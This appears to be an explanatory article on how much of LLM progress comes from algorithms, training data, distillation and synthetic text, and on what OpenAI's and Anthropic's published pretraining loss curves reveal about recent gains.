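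Steady exponential gains measured against an old method therefore don't show that anyone is improving on current methods. Steven Byrnes (2026) makes this argument against the eight-month halving time in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better architectures and optimisers have produced a less than tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he is far from an expert, and his estimate rests largely on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, with an allowance for methods they left out.

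Small developers have also gained less than large ones. For a training run of 10^16 FLOPs, the reconstruction gives a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over the period, whereas Moore's law alone would give 32-fold in a decade.

This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought notes that one such proposal assumes the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would soon undermine a fixed limit. If much of that decline came from using a few methods at ever larger scales, a limit would stay effective for longer. Forethought adds that restricting research instead, while compute keeps growing, would work less well than supporters hope. With enough compute, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so someone would probably discover the Transformer.

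### Gains at small scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide advances into compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency. The lower figure comes from the original Transformer paper, in which it matched the best earlier English-to-French translation system with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOPs instead of 7.7 × 10^19. They estimate gains of about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they class as compute-independent.

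They then tested several changes on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 and 110 million parameters:

| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention runs the same attention calculation faster on a chip, but hardly reduces the number of operations. Multi-query attention saves memory when a trained model generates text, and in sparse attention each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query and sparse attention made the smaller model worse, while the larger model performed about as well as the baseline with them.

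The results only partly support the distinction between compute-independent and compute-dependent changes. The supposedly compute-independent changes lost much of their benefit when the model doubled in size, and the compute-dependent ones never reached an actual gain. The two sizes are so close together that either trend could be an accident of the set-up. The combined gains come close to the product of the separate ones (3.65 and 1.92), so training changes don't always overlap as much as the Retro Transformer suggests.

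Small-scale experiments can make an idea look worse or better than it would at large scale. A researcher who tested sparse attention only on the smaller model would have dropped it. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting chips would slow progress but not stop it, because some advances work at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues emphasize that limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress. These claims are compatible, and the practical question is how fast methods improve when scale stays fixed.

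The nanoGPT speedrun offers unusually good evidence on which changes produced the gains. It is a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI model to help classify the changes. Ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries sped up training 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0-fold, and inventions made in the contest 1.6-fold. Simple changes produced much of the speedup. For example, one contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released library for attention.

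Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, converts the speedup into a factor of about 1.6 per year at fixed data and model size, spreading the gain over the seven years from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. Over the contest's own two years, the factor would be more than 6 per year. The longer period makes more sense because the starting code was close to the 2019 design and METR's figures show that contestants mostly applied ideas that already existed. Gundlach also estimates how many operations each record used and finds that nearly all of the saved time came from doing fewer operations. Faster use of the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1.

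The speedrun rate of 1.6 nearly matches the 1.58 that Gundlach derives from the earlier paper for models of about 10^18 FLOPs, but this is partly a coincidence. The 1.58 covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to the Transformer, whereas every speedrun model is already a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the only years both sources cover, the paper's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on this task or at this size, and that the paper missed some real improvements. A separate experiment, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, gives a lower rate of about 1.24 a year for public model recipes from 2019 to 2025.

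For small Transformers trained on fixed data, the controlled evidence suggests gains of 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, well below the several-fold yearly gains in the historical estimates. When speedrun contestants tried their recipe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gain was similar to the one at 124 million, or slightly smaller. These data show no sign of another change like the Transformer.

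### Mixture-of-experts and newer optimisers

The reconstruction stops in 2023 and assigns mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2, taken from earlier studies. That figure is probably too low for current models. In an ordinary, "dense" Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This allows the model to have far more total parameters without more operations per token.

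Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure how much more efficiently mixture-of-experts models use compute than dense models. The gain rose as the router used a smaller share of the experts and as training compute increased, following a power law. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOPs for a model that uses about 3% of its experts per token. To test the formula, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them used per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

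If this holds more widely, scale-dependent changes account for even more than 88% of the historical gain, as Forethought argues, and the comparison with ordinary Transformers should show some progress over time instead of none. Gundlach and colleagues respond that the better ways of scaling up the number of experts came after the period they studied. The gain is also measured only in operations. A developer still needs enough memory for all 17.5 billion parameters and fast connections between the chips that hold them.

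New optimisers have brought smaller gains. AdamW, the standard choice for years, sets the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, which came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. SOAP also accounts for relationships between parameters in the same matrix.

Muon's reported advantage over AdamW ranges from a factor of 1.1 to more than 2, and much of the variation comes from how well researchers tuned AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a comparison of 11 optimisers, traces one widely cited factor of 2 partly to an unusually low learning rate for AdamW. For SOAP, it found gains of a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 on models of 300 and 520 million parameters, slightly below the original claim of 1.4.

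Unlike many speedrun tricks, Muon also works on much larger models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested SOAP and Muon at Nvidia on models with several billion parameters and trillions of training tokens. Both consistently beat AdamW. They also continued to work well with as many as 100 million tokens per update, while AdamW's results got worse. Larger updates are easier to divide among many chips, so some of the benefit may appear as shorter training times rather than fewer operations.

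## Better training data as a source of progress

Experiments on architectures and optimisers usually keep the training text fixed, but developers have changed the text they use a great deal since 2019. Better text can make a model more capable without requiring more training compute.

### From web pages to a training set

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Developers first extract the readable text from each page, because the code around it takes up far more space than the text itself. They then remove duplicates, so the model doesn't spend compute on many copies of the same passage, and filter out text they consider poor. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of the archive common filters keep:

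| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition within the document | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a trained classifier) | 2.1% |

The classifier in the last row is a small model that predicts whether a document resembles examples of good text. It scores every document, and the developers keep only the highest-scoring ones. For DCLM-Baseline, the examples were answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of instructions with model answers. The developers chose these examples by training models on the text selected using different sets of examples and comparing the models' benchmark scores.

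*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study done partly at Apple, used benchmarks more directly. It ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions from ten benchmarks. In more than 500 training runs, this gave a compute-equivalent gain of 4.7 over a pool with only basic cleaning, and about 2 over DCLM-Baseline's classifier. The gain over the pool ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

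Some of this gain comes from choosing text that resembles the target benchmarks. Models trained on the selected text beat DCLM-Baseline on the ten target benchmarks but scored lower on 39 others (44.2 against 46.3). When the team selected text to resemble those 39 instead, the models did well on both groups.

Developers also choose how much of the training data comes from web pages, books, code and other sources. The best mixture is hard to guess intuitively. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment on a collection of web text and hand-picked sources, in which raising the web share to between 40 and 70% made models substantially better.

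### Millidge's argument

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He wants them to model compute, algorithms and data as three separate causes, instead of attributing everything except compute to algorithms.

Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their architectures and training methods are almost identical, but Qwen3 is far better, and he credits its data. He also points to Microsoft's Phi models, which improved greatly at a fixed size, and to Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of labelled and expert-written data with revenues of around $1 billion each. He mostly uses "better data" to mean data closer to the tasks that developers measure. He expects Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

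Millidge acknowledges that his evidence is professional experience and suggestive comparisons, not measurements. Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, so the comparison with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Revenue measures how much developers spend on data, not how much it improves their models. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls Millidge's case the best he knows for this position but isn't sure the numbers support it, because some researchers who tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Ho's own 2024 analysis attributed most progress to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result.

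Millidge also proposed a proper test: training each combination of old and new model recipes and old and new data with the same compute. He expected the data to make the bigger difference.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

Patel and Han ran essentially this test for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. They chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its developers filtered it with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

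Patel and Han trained models at five levels of compute, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs, and varied the number of parameters at each level to find the best balance between model size and amount of training text. Every run used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They calculated each gain from the least compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the 2019 version's score.

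At 10^19 FLOPs, the newer data gave a gain of a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipe a factor of 3.7. That is a factor of 1.51 a year for data, compared with the 1.24 mentioned earlier for recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains.

They also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. A model that adds one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, so newer data helped old and new recipes by similar amounts. The two gains look less independent when measured in compute. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44-fold, which overstates the total by a factor of about three.

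How much a dataset appears to improve a model also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Training on The Pile, which draws on 22 sources including patents, medical papers and computer code, led to much worse scores than training on the older OpenWebText. Most of that material is little help with simple questions in ordinary English, but it might have raised scores on a test of medicine or programming.

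The larger doubt is about scale, since Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, 50 million times the compute of Patel and Han's largest run. Some recipe changes only show their full benefit in large runs. Patel and Han think model research mattered mainly because it made large runs possible. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or slow down unacceptably, and many inventions removed these obstacles. Small runs don't have these problems, so compute-equivalent gains measured in them leave out the benefit of solving them. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they consider their figures for recipes more uncertain than the error bars suggest.

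These results don't account for the progress that the ablation study by Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained. Co-author Alex Fogelson has clarified that the study doesn't claim data must make up the remainder, or that its results explain improvements in capability more broadly. The ablation study measured loss, while Patel and Han measured benchmark scores, and the relationship between the two is not well understood.

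### Filtering in larger runs

Data curation may also matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model can store little, so its developer must choose the text carefully, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts.

The Apple study supports this. The best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOPs to 30% at 10^23, roughly following

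share kept (in %) = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

where C is training compute. A 10,000-fold increase in compute therefore raises the share tenfold. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, less than the largest runs use, but it might not hold that far out. The pool had also already had basic cleaning, so even 100% would not mean training on raw web pages.

Mohri and colleagues trained models repeatedly on a random sample of 670 million tokens from raw web pages and on five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, while a model with 15 million parameters never did as well with it as with most of the filtered versions. Adding documents with their words in random order even helped the larger models, perhaps because such documents still show which words tend to occur together. The team's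 extrapolation suggests that training on all 240 trillion tokens of its version of Common Crawl would beat training on the RefinedWeb version at around 10^30 FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest current runs, so filtering raw web text should still help for now.

A strict filter also leaves less text, which forces a large run to repeat it. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), training only on the highest-quality text made models worse beyond about 10^21 FLOPs, and keeping all the text but labelling its quality worked better. However, *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that higher-quality text consistently gave a lower loss when the amount of repetition was equal. Repetition therefore seems to be the main drawback of strict filtering. It is a large drawback for commercial models, which often train on more than 15 trillion tokens.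 Keeping the top 10% of the Apple study's main pool would leave only 630 billion tokens.

For these reasons, the 12-fold gain from public datasets is probably larger than the gain from curation at the frontier. It also leaves out synthetic text and material that developers buy or commission.

### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model can train on text that a "teacher" model wrote, or on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they show which other tokens were plausible.

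An early example of distillation is DistilBERT, a 2019 copy of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The developer needs BERT first, so the two training runs together use 103% of BERT's compute, and the saving of more than 30-fold applies only to DistilBERT's own run. Distillation is worthwhile when one teacher trains many students, or when the student serves so many users that its lower running cost matters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the recent gains in inference efficiency to distillation.

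Distillation can also get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 300 million parameters each on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. They then distilled the group into one model of the same size, which kept 83% of the group's improvement over the best single model. The distilled model reached a lower loss than the team predicts for any single model trained directly on that text, however large. This method saves data but takes the compute of at least eight training runs.

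### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a model write new pretraining text, or rewrite existing web pages in a clearer style or as questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in more than 1,000 training runs at Meta. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and models trained only on model-written textbook chapters did notably worse.

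*BeyondWeb* (2025) reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data, and 2.7 times faster than on an earlier synthetic dataset. The company behind it sells data curation, which is a reason to give more weight to Kang and colleagues' similar result.

Part of the benefit may be a form of distillation. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator, and most of their students were much smaller. But they found that generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily write better training text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also found that the gains eventually stop growing as the generator becomes more capable.

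The two studies reached different results for larger student models. Kang and colleagues found synthetic text less favourable for larger models, while the 2026 study found bigger gains for a model with 1.5 billion parameters than for one with 300 million. The 2026 study had only 200 million tokens of real text, and a large model has more to gain from extra text when real text is that scarce.

Some researchers fear "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output lose variety and get worse. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it when training on rewritten text, but they did see some of the predicted patterns when training on mixtures that included synthetic textbooks. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, whereas the theory is mainly about repeated rounds.

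### Repeating the same text

A developer short of text can also go through it more than once. Each pass is called an epoch. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

where U is the number of different tokens, D is the total including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss in one pass. Suppose a model goes through 1 billion tokens four times and ends up as good as if it had read 3.1 billion fresh ones. The 3 billion repeats then did the work of 2.1 billion fresh tokens, so η is 0.7.

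In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeats fell to one half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for those trained on 300. Compared with the same amount of fresh text, the increase in loss was almost proportional to

(R − 1) × N/U

where R is the number of epochs and N the number of parameters. Doubling the size of the model therefore roughly doubles the cost of repetition, unless the developer also doubles the amount of different text. With 1 billion different tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise found that each further epoch does more harm than the last, and that larger models suffer more.

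Better training settings can delay the damage. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorization. Combining stronger weight decay with averaging over many models could match the standard method's best possible loss with about a fifth of the text. This estimate assumes unlimited compute and comes from an experiment with 200 million tokens, but the team's extrapolation suggests that the reduction would be similar for larger datasets.

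### The limited stock of human text

According to Kim and colleagues, the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. To estimate when developers would run out of text, Villalobos and colleagues started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, with 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they put the stock at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10 to 40% of the text is good enough to use and that repetition multiplies its value by 3 to 5, which leaves the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

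The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The team's median date for reaching that size is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. In an earlier version of the forecast, the team expected high-quality text to run out in 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that developers had since learned to make better use of the data they already had, including by training on it several times.

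The shortage will be worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, increasing the model size, N, shrinks only A/N^α, so if the amount of data, D, stops growing, the loss, L, can't fall below E + B/D^β. Better curation lowers that limit, but a developer who has already replaced raw web text with the best available selection can't make the same improvement again. Patel and Han note that most of the datasets in their experiment are selections from the same Common Crawl.

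Rewriting text, repeating it and training groups of models can all lower the limit further, but they require compute. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), synthetic text made from a small dataset worked much better than repeating the dataset, and producing it took 19 to 27% of the total compute. A shortage of human text would therefore probably slow the gains from data rather than end them, and developers would have to use compute to produce text they used to collect from the web. Patel and Han warn that the main source of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic text added little. They have no particular reason to expect this, but their experiment didn't test it.

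## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining loss figures show

Experiments on small public models can't show how pretraining has improved inside the largest companies, which until late 2026 kept their loss figures private. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. Pachocki published because he was proposing that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can understand and monitor their models better.

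### From predictions to a curve

Each point on such a curve represents one pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning. The developer runs the model on a fixed set of text that was not in its training data and calculates the average loss per token, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model that has read "I" might give "really" a probability of 0.25, then "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is their average, 1.46. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 4.3, which means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

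OpenAI's test text is code from its own codebase. Code is more predictable than most prose because brackets must close and names recur, so the losses are low.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can store it in less space. At a loss of 0.99, a million tokens of code would fit in about 179 kilobytes, not counting the model itself. At a loss of 0.76, they would fit in about 137 kilobytes.

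A larger training run, a better architecture and better data all lower the loss, and the loss curve doesn't show how much each contributed. In scaling-law terms, the curve tracks the effective compute of pretraining. Loss has some advantages over benchmark scores, because the inference budget doesn't affect it and it has no 100% score for models to reach. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

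### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has privately tracked pretraining loss since at least 2019 and has measured it on its own code since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the most recent models.

Pachocki links these levels to what the models could do. For example, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in the algorithms for training AI, with AI systems contributing, could come as early as 2027.

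The first part of this is an observation made after the fact. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Over the same years, OpenAI also changed its post-training and let models reason for longer, so another developer's model with an equally low loss might not solve the same problems. The curve is therefore a weak basis for predicting when the next discoveries will come, even if the loss continues to fall on schedule.

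The middle of the curve is nearly flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. GPT-4.5 did better but was a larger model. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

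That may be right about capability, but pretraining methods could have improved even if the loss stayed flat. If a developer's methods became three times as efficient and it used a third of the compute, the loss would stay the same and the model would be cheaper to train. The historical estimates of software progress would count this as a threefold gain. Outsiders need the training compute behind each point to tell whether methods improved or stood still, and Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with FLOPs on the horizontal axis.

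### The faster fall in 2026

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR fitted two joined straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. On these lines, the loss fell further in the nine months from February to November 2026 than in the three years before.

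The ratio depends a lot on how the earlier trend is fitted. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the loss dropped by 0.08 within about a year and then hardly moved. The rate of 0.022 averages that drop with the long flat stretch after it. The ratio is even larger if the 2026 rate is compared with the flat stretch alone, but the 2026 rate is at most about twice as fast as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own range is four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

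A ratio of slopes also says little about how much pretraining improved, because loss isn't proportional to effective compute. Under the scaling law, steady exponential growth in effective compute produces a curve that gradually flattens towards the floor. A curve that becomes steeper therefore requires effective compute to grow faster than before, and how much faster depends on the floor. Take a fall from 0.90 to 0.78, roughly the size of the one in 2026, and the invented exponent of 0.15 from the first section:

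| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 to 0.48 | 4.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.28 | 11 times |
| 0.7 | 0.20 to 0.08 | 450 times |

An increase of 4.4 times in nine months would be unremarkable for a company that was also buying more chips, but an increase of 450 times would be very hard to explain. The loss figures alone are not enough to determine which row is closest to the truth.

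One explanation for the break, proposed by the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and accumulated computing capacity at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining of GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for at least one further increase in scale. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the default and criticises METR for leaving it out.

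Mowshowitz's reading of the chart partly supports gw. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the fall only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a large model. The later part, down to GPT-6.2 and the internal model, went well below that level.

AI systems may instead have been speeding up the research itself by then, which would be more consequential. If so, the loss should keep falling quickly in 2027, whereas a backlog would run out and the loss would soon fall more slowly again. Nine months of data from one company can't show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

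### Why capability scores show no matching break

Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or the METR Capability Index (MCI), METR's own similar measure. Both are based on finished models' test scores, which might be expected to rise much faster if pretraining suddenly began improving much faster.

AI capabilities also appear to have sped up in the middle of OpenAI's flat stretch. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks accelerated when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Those models improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning.

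In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that a benchmark score depends on two things, the quality of the pretrained model and how well the finished model uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so better use of them can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. How much each factor contributes has varied over time in OpenAI's models. On this account, capability rose steadily through 2026 because pretraining contributed more than before and better use of tokens contributed less.

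This is a hypothesis, and METR describes its notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, but the hypothesis does fit the differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the ECI scores of OpenAI's best models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Anthropic's scores had a similar break only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving later. Because the companies adopted the new methods at different times, an industry-wide trend line mixes several such breaks, and there is no reason to expect it to bend when one company's loss does.

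### Possible distortions

Loss is averaged per token, so changing the tokenizer changes the loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the text exactly as well as before, the loss per token rises to 0.947, an increase as large as two years of decline at the earlier rate.

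Without a correction, the tokenizer change could have hidden real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI also switched to a tokenizer with shorter tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. All the models are tested on the same code, so much of the luck in selecting it affects them equally and cancels out when they are compared. But a small set can't establish whether the same pattern would appear on other kinds of text. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

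Measuring loss on code raises a further doubt. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training data. A model that trains on more code, or on code written in the style of OpenAI's engineers, will predict OpenAI's code better but may not predict anything else better. OpenAI kept the test files out of training, but the training data could still include similar files. The Apple study of data selection found a similar effect with benchmarks. A second curve, measured on prose or scientific papers, would show how much this matters.

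Kaplan makes a related criticism. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, he warns that developers can shift the loss figure through how they set up training and format the evaluation. This is mainly a problem if loss is used to set a limit that companies want to stay under. OpenAI had no such incentive when it recorded most of these figures, because it used them privately to guide its own research.

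### Anthropic's curve and its training compute

Anthropic's loss also falls over time. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, it seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept declining and OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this if some of OpenAI's acceleration was recovery from a stall, but a stall at OpenAI can't explain even a modest acceleration at Anthropic.

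Anthropic measured its loss on its own codebase, so the same value means something different at each company. oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared, and only with care. If one company's code has twice as much loss above the floor as the other's, the same improvement in a model lowers its loss by twice as much. Comparing how much each company's own slope changed is safer.

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He contrasts it with compute, so he probably means software progress broadly, including better data. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOPs of training compute. That is under a fifth of the 5 × 10^26 that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pretraining runs. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used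 for Claude models have typically been too high.

This is the best evidence so far that a leading developer can advance the frontier without the largest training run. It also affects estimates of software progress, because analysts who overestimate a model's compute by a factor of 3 wrongly attribute a threefold gain to scale.

The yearly rate changes if outsiders' error grew over time. If they had always overestimated by a factor of 3, every model's estimate would shift by the same factor and the trend would not change. If they overestimated by a factor of 1.5 in 2024 and 3 in 2026, they missed a factor of 2 over two years, or about 1.4 a year. An estimated gain of 6 times a year for a series of Claude models would then become about 8.5 times a year.

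Kaplan's account is hard to reconcile with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their data, which end in March 2025, compare many developers with very different amounts of compute, while Kaplan describes how capabilities grew over time. Both can be true if scale explains most of the performance gap between a leader and a small competitor, and better methods explain most of the leader's improvement since the previous year. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better methods takes many experiments.

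### Models with similar loss and different capability

The clearest limit of loss as a measure comes from models that share nearly the same value. oaoage reproduces Kaplan's comparison, which uses AECI, Anthropic's internal counterpart to the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in capability on AECI. On the ECI, a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of the time horizon. If a point on AECI is worth the same, the 22-point gap corresponds to more than four doublings. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern on a smaller scale, as Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

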